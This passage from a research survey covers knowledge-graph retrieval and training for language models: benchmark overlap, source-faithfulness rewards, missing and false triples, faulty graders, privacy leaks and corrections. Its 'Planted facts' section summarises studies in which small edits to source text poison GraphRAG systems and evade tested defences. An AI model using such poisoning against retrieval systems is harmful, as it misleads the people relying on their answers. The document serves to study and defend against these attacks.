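In the main text of their paper, they claim "strict separation" between training and test questions in both paths and entities. In the appendix, however, they explain that they deliberately let the two sets share entities and individual triples so that the test could cover medicine broadly. Most test questions share at least one triple with a training question.

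This follows the procedure of Dedhia and colleagues, who removed a training question only if it matched a test question's complete path or closely resembled its wording. A training question about the path from Marie Curie through Pierre Curie to Paris could therefore stay, even if a test question continued that path to France.

To see whether the overlap affected accuracy, Kansal and Jha measured the longest run of consecutive triples that each test question shared with any training question. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared triple and 78.4% on those with a run of three, with no clear trend in between.

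The last group contains only 1.0% of the 3,675 questions, or about 37, so 78.4% means about 29 correct answers, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. If the researchers removed all complete matches, this group can contain only four-hop and five-hop questions, because a three-hop test path with three matching triples would be identical to a training path. The group without overlap can include questions of every length, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups may reflect question length as well as overlap.

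The overall score of 83.6% is a better check. If the 82.0% comes from the same run, questions with at least one shared triple must have scored about 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than those with none. Familiar triples may have helped a little, but the analysis makes it unlikely that the model succeeded mainly by reciting chains it had seen.

A test question that shares no triple with the training questions can still involve familiar entities, and it uses the same relation labels, question format and style of wrong options. The count also ignores shared triples that are not next to each other, so if the first, third and fifth triples of a five-hop path appeared in separate training questions, the longest run would still be one.

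This matters most for the comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were not trained on questions from this graph. The smaller model's lead over them therefore doesn't show that it is better at medical reasoning in general. The gain from reinforcement learning over fine-tuning alone is a fairer comparison, since both versions were trained on the same questions.

Kansal and Jha's model may lose much of its lead over GPT-5.2 on tests other than ICD-Bench, as the earlier QwQ-Med-3's small gains on outside tests suggest. Questions written by doctors or drawn from an unrelated medical graph would test the model better. Letting GPT-5.2 use the UMLS-based graph while answering ICD-Bench would also show how much of the gap comes from missing facts.

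Circular testing can also inflate the score of a system that uses a graph only while answering. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested the graph database of Samyama, the company where they work. Looking up facts in a public medical graph changed four models' accuracy on MedQA by at most 3.4 points in either direction. They then invented drugs and diseases, put them in a graph and wrote questions from it. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions rose from 21.3%, about the level of guessing, to 100% when it used the graph.

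That result shows that a graph can supply facts the model lacks. But the questions were written so that the graph would contain every answer, and a graph may not contain the answer to a real question. In a related test, a simple lookup program with no language model also scored 100%. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put another set of invented facts in ordinary text, giving the model the relevant passage worked as well as using a graph.

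Real facts that are new to a model are harder to test. One test covered 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without the graph, the models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, mostly because a drug's name often contains clues to its use.

### Rewards for agreeing with the source

A model that reads a source during training can learn to repeat the source's claims whether or not they are true. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately encouraged this behaviour. Their method, CANOE, is for tasks such as summarising a legal document, where the model should report what the text says even if the text contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere.

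GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question from each triple in a set collected from Wikidata. For some examples, the tail entity was first replaced with a similar but false one, so (Paris, capital of, France) might become (Paris, capital of, Italy). A model given the resulting passage earns the reward for a correct answer if it writes "Italy", but not if it writes "France".

One of their tests, FaithEval, uses passages that contradict common knowledge. After training, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer supported by the passage 74.6% of the time, up from 52.0%. When the researchers removed the passages and asked for the true answers, the model was about as accurate as before, so training had not noticeably damaged its recall of facts.

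False passages may not be necessary to teach this habit. Si and colleagues repeated the training with true passages instead, and average accuracy on the short-answer tests, several of which contain false passages, still rose from 51.9% to 67.8%. It reached 73.1% when training included false passages.

Developers can unintentionally create the same incentive for an agent that searches a graph. Suppose the graph wrongly gives Lyon as Pierre Curie's birthplace, and developers use the graph to write a question about his birthplace and its answer. An agent that repeats "Lyon" from the graph earns the reward, while one that correctly answers "Paris" from memory does not. Training then favours trust in the graph, and a test written from the same graph would mark the wrong answer as correct.

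An answer key from another source would reverse the rewards. Graph-R1 comes closer to this arrangement, because its questions come from existing test sets and a language model builds its graph separately. If that graph contained the error but the key listed "Paris", an agent that repeated "Lyon" would lose the reward for its answer. KG-R1 is less protected against such errors, because the graph it searches and the answers in WebQSP both come from Freebase.

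Training on a source that is always right can also hurt performance. *GraphSeer* (2026) describes a system that uses a knowledge graph to find images. Its developers trained it with links that always connected a photo to the correct part of the graph. The results got worse because the model learned to rely too much on the graph context, which was wrong for a third of the test photos.

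## Missing, false and planted facts (2025–2026)

Real graphs lack many facts and contain some false ones, and an attacker may have planted a few. Even a low error rate matters when a question takes several hops. If each triple is correct with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, the triples in a path of *k* are all correct with probability 0.95^*k*, which is 86% for the three hops in the Curie question and 77% for five.

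| Share of triples that are right | One hop | Three hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

Missing facts compound in the same way. If a graph holds 90% of the facts that questions need, and 95% of those are correct, each hop succeeds with probability 0.855 and a five-hop path with probability 0.46.

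Errors are rarely independent, since one misread passage can produce several false triples. When errors cluster, the same number usually affects fewer paths. A flawed path can also lead to the right answer. For example, a graph that wrongly gave Lyon as Pierre Curie's birthplace would still give the right country. The percentages therefore describe how often the evidence is sound, and answers can be right more often than that.

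### Deleting facts from a graph

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted triples from Freebase and measured how well three systems still answered questions (*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*). One system, G-Retriever, selects a small connected part of the graph and passes it to the language model. The table shows accuracy on WebQSP, measured as the average share of a question's listed answers that appear in the response.

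| Graph | RoG | Think-on-Graph | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.8% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| 20% of triples deleted at random | 72.2% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| One triple deleted from a shortest path to the answer | 65.4% | 38.3% | 49.4% |
| No graph | 50.5% | 34.6% | 29.7% |

Deleting one triple on the path did more harm than randomly deleting a fifth of the graph, because most randomly deleted triples are unrelated to the question. The systems also made little use of alternative paths. Without the triple (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada), all three failed to name the country he was born in (RoG answered "London"), although the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that the city is in Canada.

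Some deleted facts could not be worked out from what remained, so part of the loss was unavoidable. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues therefore deleted only triples that a rule could reconstruct. For example, if one man is a child's father and another is the child's uncle, the two may be brothers. All six systems they tested found the answer less often without the direct triple, even in a simple graph of family relations. RoG and GNN-RAG, which need training, lost less than systems that rely on prompts alone. A rule had to hold in only 30% of the recorded cases, so some of the rules are weak, but the researchers report separately checking that the questions remained answerable.

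They also replaced entity names with random numbers to stop the models from answering from memory. Restoring the names consistently raised scores, which they take as a sign of memorised knowledge. But names also make a list of facts easier to understand, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

Where facts are missing from the graph matters as much as how many are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared 13 systems on 1,050 of Zhang and colleagues' Wikidata questions. They gave each system the supporting facts for a question, then deleted about 30% of them. Deleting the facts nearest the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Deleting facts attached to the entity in the question, but not to the answer, lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and raised it for some systems, in one case by 24.1 points.

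The Curie question suggests why. Deleting (Paris, capital of, France) removes the only mention of France. Deleting (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie) also breaks the path, but France is still in the list, and a model looking for a country may pick it. A system that keeps its score after the second kind of deletion may not have followed the remaining facts to the answer.

Losses were also larger when little other evidence was available. For the four language models that read the facts directly, deleting facts near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points on questions with few supporting facts and 7.4 points on those with many. Qwen2.5 7B had the second-highest score on complete evidence but lost the most of the 13 systems.

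### Filling the gaps

Generate-on-Graph, a 2024 system, has the language model write the triples it cannot find. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) compared it with their own system, TGComplete, which adds a triple only if it finds supporting text. They used Qwen2.5 7B on samples of 300 questions, with critical triples deleted at a rate of 40%.

| System | CWQ, exact match | WebQSP, exact match |
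|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 13.0% | 39.7% |
| Think-on-Graph | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| Generate-on-Graph | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| TGComplete | 38.3% | 68.3% |

Think-on-Graph did worse than the same model without a graph, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found that an incomplete graph was still better than none. The deletions here targeted facts that the questions needed, and the language model was much smaller than theirs. Whether a damaged graph helps evidently depends on which facts are missing and how large the model is.

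The two systems that add triples did far better, but most of the triples they added were not the deleted ones. On CWQ, only 2.6% of Generate-on-Graph's additions and 15.2% of TGComplete's exactly matched a deleted triple. Of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ, 66% could be reached through true triples alone, another 31% came directly from the language model, and only about 3% depended on an added triple without textual support.

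Kang and colleagues also found that textual support is a weak sign that an added triple is true. For 76% to 96% of the correct additions, no single passage in their collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles stated the triple. Combining passages or searching the wider web might find support for more. But a system that accepts only supported triples will reject many true ones. Between 24% and 50% of the triples that TGComplete rejected were correct.

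Another approach is to fall back on text when the graph is inadequate. The agent in *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning, searches the web more often as the graph becomes less complete, and it beat Generate-on-Graph at every level of completeness tested. *A2RAG* (2026) reports that randomly deleting nodes sharply reduced what graph-only retrieval could find, while a system that used the remaining graph to locate passages in the original documents recovered more of the evidence. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tested false triples as well as missing ones, using a system that checks whether the evidence is sufficient and consults the text if not. The system's F1 stayed nearly constant, while competing systems got worse, especially when the faults were within two hops of the entities in the question.

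Random deletion only roughly imitates real gaps, because facts about obscure people and recent events are more likely to be missing than facts about Paris. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* makes this objection and offers questions based on real changes in knowledge. On 200 of these questions, TGComplete scored 14.5% and Generate-on-Graph 13.5%, far below their results with random deletions.

### Errors behind correct answers

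A false triple is harder to notice than a missing one because the system still returns an answer. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which can become a triple with the opposite meaning.

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) presents a system that makes such errors traceable. A language model extracts triples and quotes the words that support each one, and a program finds those words in the source. A language model then turns the question into a database query. The database computes the answer, so no language model can add anything to it at the last step.

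Along with the answer, the database returns a formula showing which triples it used. Multiplication means that it used triples together, and addition means that either would do. Suppose the three triples for the Curie question are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and a second passage, giving *t*₄, also records Pierre Curie's birth in Paris. The formula for "France" is

*t*₁ × (*t*₂ + *t*₄) × *t*₃.

If *t*₂ turns out to rest on a misreading, the answer still stands because of *t*₄. If *t*₁ is false, the derivation fails.

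El Amrani and Galárraga examined 200 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The database returned an answer in 327 of the 400 cases, and in 311 they could trace it all the way back to the words in the source. They describe two correct answers that rested on errors:

- Asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* comes from, the system answered "India". The supporting text described the film as Indian, not the director.
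- Asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, it correctly answered "1986". Both triples it used were true, but the query never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game.

An ordinary accuracy test would have counted both as successes. In a third case, the database returned no answer because the graph had two nodes for the same man, one linked to his son and the other to his date of birth.

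These are examples, and El Amrani and Galárraga do not report how common such errors were. The language model had the expected answer and the reasoning evidence while it built the graph and wrote the query, so the 327 answers do not indicate how the system would perform on new questions. Even with this help, the system returned an answer to only 134 of the 200 MuSiQue questions.

Most graph systems cannot trace an answer this exactly, because a language model reads the retrieved facts and writes the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) reports that removing the entities an agent cited often changed its answer, but that entities it visited without citing also influenced the answer. Checking only the cited facts could therefore miss a false fact that affected the answer.

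### Checking triples one at a time

Developers can also look for false triples before anyone asks a question. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a triple is true. The model first decides whether it can judge the triple from memory. If not, it turns the triple into a search query, reads the results and rewrites the query as needed, for up to eight turns.

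Training began with supervised fine-tuning on successful examples from a larger model, followed by GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one. Each search after the first reduced the reward slightly, because a company may have millions of triples to check.

On T-REx triples whose relations were rare in training, the model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples) was 0.871, compared with 0.777 for an untrained model with a single search. GRPO cut the average number of searches from 3.24 to 1.63 without reducing accuracy.

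The false triples in that test were artificial, made by replacing the tail entity with a similar one. A second test used a Korean company's automatically built graph, where the errors were real and people had labelled 337 triples true and 114 false. The trained model's macro-F1 was only 0.608 here, with an F1 of 0.794 for the true triples and 0.422 for the false ones. Labelling every triple true would give a higher F1 for the true triples, 0.855, but would find no errors. The model is therefore more useful for choosing triples for people to review than for deleting them automatically.

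### A faulty graph as a grader

When a graph supplies rewards, its faults affect what the model learns. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and wrongly rejects a correct one with probability *b*. If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the expected score is 0.1 + 0.7*p*. Raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% raises it from 0.45 to 0.52, a gain of 0.07 instead of the 0.10 that a perfect grader would give. The score still favours correct answers as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1 it carries no information, and above 1 it favours wrong answers.

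The formula assumes that mistakes fall at random on individual answers. A false triple instead affects every answer to the same question in the same way. If the graph gives Lyon as Pierre Curie's birthplace, the grader always rejects "Paris" and always accepts "Lyon". For a model choosing between those two answers, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the expected score is 1 − *p*. If the model answers "Paris" three times and "Lyon" once, GRPO makes the false answer more likely.

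The same grader may look good when its results are averaged over thousands of questions. If 5% of the answer keys are false and the model rarely gives the false answers, *b* is 0.05 and *a* is close to 0. The model can improve overall while it learns the wrong answer to particular questions.

A false answer key also does more harm if the model sometimes produces the false answer. If all its answers are "Paris", they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from that question under outcome-based GRPO. Plausible errors are therefore more dangerous than absurd ones. Multiple-choice questions increase the risk by listing the false answer among the options, and supervised fine-tuning on the same faulty material trains the model on the error directly.

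A path reward can favour a falsehood even when the final answer is correct. Kansal and Jha's formula treats the recorded path as ground truth. Suppose the path runs from Marie Curie to Pierre Curie, Lyon and France, and the question asks in which country her husband was born. A response that names those four entities and answers "France" earns 1.6. A response that gives the same answer but correctly names Paris instead of Lyon matches three of the four entities and earns 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.3. If the model writes both responses as a pair, training favours the one with the false birthplace. Reasoning along a true path that is missing from the graph also earns less, which is the false-negative problem.

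No published study appears to have deliberately corrupted a knowledge graph, used it to reward a language model and measured what the model learned. *The Mechanism Matters* does use graphs to guide reinforcement learning, but its agents move through small grid worlds with keys and doors. A false triple would also do less damage under the stricter reward shaping the paper describes than under the path rewards used with language models.

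Experiments with ordinary answer keys give indirect evidence, but their results conflict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy was 8–10% lower after training on noisy data than on clean data. A model trained on entirely noisy data did no better than one rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its average reward on noisy data was nevertheless 149% higher, so a high training reward did not show that the model was learning well.

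The experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is closer to the Lyon case. For a chosen share of 2,048 training questions, researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer across 96 sampled responses. Qwen models still improved on new questions even when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new questions, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. A model that does well on new questions may still have learned a particular false fact, such as that Pierre Curie was born in Lyon.

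### Planted facts

An attacker can choose which facts to falsify, so a few changes can do far more harm than the same number of accidental errors. Two studies tested this on systems that build graphs from documents. In both, the attacker had no access to the system's graph or language model.

| Study | Access assumed | Text changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, broad attack | Editing a small part of the existing text | 60 of 134,072 words | Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% |
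| Wen and colleagues, targeted attack | Editing a small part of the existing text | 48 of 94,496 words | Succeeded on 93.1% of chosen questions |
| Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, older attack | Adding text, without seeing the existing text | Short additions for each question | Succeeded on 58–68% of questions with GraphRAG and 70–97% with plain retrieval |
| Liang and colleagues, attack designed for graphs | Adding text, without seeing the existing text | Less than the older attack needed | Succeeded on up to 98% of questions |

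The broad attack changed less than 0.05% of the text, but its texts were small, with about as many words as a long novel. In a larger collection that states important facts many times, the same share of altered words might do less damage.

Liang and colleagues' results show that a graph can both protect a system from attacks and expose it to them. On MuSiQue questions, the older attack succeeded 88.4% of the time against plain retrieval, 57.6% against GraphRAG and 59.6% against LightRAG. While building the graph, the language model sometimes left out the planted claims or gave precedence to the accurate text beside them. GraphRAG also prioritises well-connected entities, and newly planted ones usually have few links. But many questions can depend on the same relation, so an attack designed for graphs can affect them together.

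When an attack is meant only to cause errors, Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, so the success rate includes mistakes the system would have made anyway. A rate of 58% can therefore overstate the effect of the planted text, though this does not explain the differences between systems.

The defences tested so far have not stopped these attacks. Liang and colleagues tried having the language model use its own knowledge to counter the planted claims, rephrasing the questions, and checking whether the model's reasoning was consistent, but their attack remained effective against all three. Wen and colleagues found that existing detection methods missed both of their attacks.

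Tracing an answer to its source doesn't solve the problem either. If someone has altered the source, GraphRAGProv would correctly show that the triple matches the altered text. AgentKGV has the same weakness if it searches the altered documents. Searching an independent collection would give a better check, and a record of who changed each document would help developers find an edit once they suspect one. Someone who tampered with a graph before offline training could also corrupt the questions and rewards, but neither study tested that.

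### Private facts

A graph can reveal private information that no single document makes obvious. Suppose every employee can read the list of people who attend a weekly meeting, but only managers can read a memo stating that the meeting is for staff under investigation. In the graph, two triples link each attendee to the investigation through the meeting, so a colleague who searches for an attendee's name could learn about the investigation.

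Access rules that apply to documents do not automatically carry over to the triples extracted from them. One safeguard is to attach the source's permissions to each triple and exclude restricted triples before the search begins. Filtering only the final answer is too late, because the model has already read the restricted triples. GraphRAG's community reports also need access controls, since a single report can combine public and restricted documents. Developers could generate separate reports for groups of users with different permissions, at extra cost.

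Even when a knowledge graph is used only offline and users cannot search it, a model trained on questions about its private facts may keep some of them in its parameters. The model cannot then restrict those facts to the users permitted to see them.

### Correcting a graph and correcting a model

In online use, replacing a false triple corrects the next search, but anything the system derived from the old triple must also be updated. In GraphRAG, a community report may repeat the error until the language model rewrites it. If the error came from a document, developers must correct the document too, or the next rebuild will restore the false triple.

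People cannot review every fact, so a system has to choose which ones to send them. Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, break a model's answers into separate claims and compare them with trusted sources. A claim goes to an expert if

priority × (1 − confidence) > cost of review.

Claims get higher priority if they are far from established knowledge or would help settle many others. With a priority of 0.8 and a review cost of 0.3, a claim held with confidence 0.4 goes to the expert, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48, which is more than 0.3. At a confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.08, so the system decides without the expert. The system then uses claims the expert confirms as trusted sources for judging later ones.

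Using evidence from Yi and colleagues' system, GPT-4o-mini answered 28.1% of questions about research papers correctly, compared with 19.8% using plain retrieval and 27.8% using GraphRAG. On a second set of questions, about long articles and stories, it scored 77.0% with their system, 66.5% with plain retrieval and 85.3% with GraphRAG. In the main tests of adding knowledge, another language model played the expert. The method depends on the first sources being right, since a trusted falsehood would make true claims look refuted, and an expert's mistake would become part of the standard for judging later claims.

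Correcting a model trained offline takes longer. If developers kept the path behind each question, as Kansal and Jha's method allows, they can find every question that used the false triple, correct them, and retrain from the start or from a version saved before the error entered. A short round of fine-tuning on the corrected fact might be enough. Fonseka and Jha used extra fine-tuning to teach a model facts it lacked, but replacing a falsehood that earlier training had rewarded is a different task. Developers would have to test the correction in several wordings and in multi-hop questions, because a model that now answers "Paris" when asked for Pierre Curie's birthplace may still reason from Lyon when the birthplace is only a step towards another answer.
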